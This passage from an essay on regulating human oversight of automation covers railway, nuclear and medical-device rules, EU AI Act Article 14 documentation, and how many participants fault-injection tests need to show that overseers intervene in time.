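Crootof and colleagues argue that regulation can do better, and cite as evidence three American regulators that treat the person and the machine as one system.

The Federal Railroad Administration has the most detailed rules, some mandatory and others recommended. Designers of equipment that automatically stops a train to prevent an accident must keep the operator actively involved and give adequate warning before the operator has to act. They must also provide timely feedback on what the automation is doing, why, and what effect the operator's actions have. This is close to the running commentary that Norman wanted from autopilots. The rules also cover screen layout: urgent information belongs in the centre, and designers may use no more than seven colours.

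The Nuclear Regulatory Commission changed its approach after the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, where an instrument showed an open valve as closed. It now requires some applicants for a reactor permit to submit a control room design that reflects the latest knowledge of how people work with machines. The regulation is general, but the accompanying guidelines run to 563 pages and include a section on automation.

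The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) is less specific, because people use medical devices in many places. Its guidance tells manufacturers to consider dim rooms, noise and moving vehicles. For certain devices of intermediate risk, such as CPR aids, manufacturers must test whether the design and labelling are good enough for the intended users.

These precedents are evidence that law can do more than require a human to be present. They are weaker evidence that detailed rules prevent accidents, because Crootof and colleagues describe what the regulators require without comparing accident rates. The researchers also acknowledge that such regulation is expensive and that some of their examples don't involve automation. All three regulators aim to prevent injury and death, which is a fairly clear goal. A rule meant to protect fairness or dignity is harder to turn into a screen layout or a test,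 because people disagree about what counts as success.

Good interface design would not have prevented the FreeStyle Libre 3 failures either. A sensor can display a wrong number perfectly clearly.

### How to show that an overseer can intervene

Under the AI Act, the provider must write technical documentation that demonstrates compliance, including with Article 14. If a medical device needs a notified body, that body checks this as part of its usual assessment. A provider that follows an officially recognised European standard is presumed to comply with the requirements the standard covers. Delays in preparing these standards were one reason for postponing the duties. The Act also calls for Commission guidelines on applying Articles 14 and 26, and the July amendment says that supporting measures should be ready in good time.

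Green would instead require vendors or agencies to evaluate, before a system is adopted, whether there is evidence that people can work with the algorithm in the way the policy assumes. For a physical device, a direct test would be to introduce a fault without warning and count how many people notice it and respond before it would cause harm.

Such a test needs more people than one might expect. If all $n$ participants intervene in time, the highest failure rate still compatible with that result, at 95% confidence, is

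$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} .$$

If none of 15 participants fails, up to 18% of overseers could still fail. Showing that fewer than 1% would fail takes 299 participants with no failures. A manufacturer could reduce the cost by testing each person several times, but people expect another fault after the first, so their later responses would look better than those of someone caught by surprise.

The test conditions matter as much as the numbers. Boeing's simulator tests left out the alerts that accompanied the real fault. A pump manufacturer could safely test wearers by showing them a false reading while the pump kept dosing from a correct one, but the test would have to include people with impaired awareness and faults that begin while wearers are asleep.

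American railway rules also require companies to record their assumptions about how people will perform, in a form that can be compared with experience in service after approval. Such a record should include assumptions like Boeing's about how quickly crews would deal with unwanted trim. The AI Act's logs and monitoring duties could support the same comparison, provided the logs record the actions of both the overseer and the machine.
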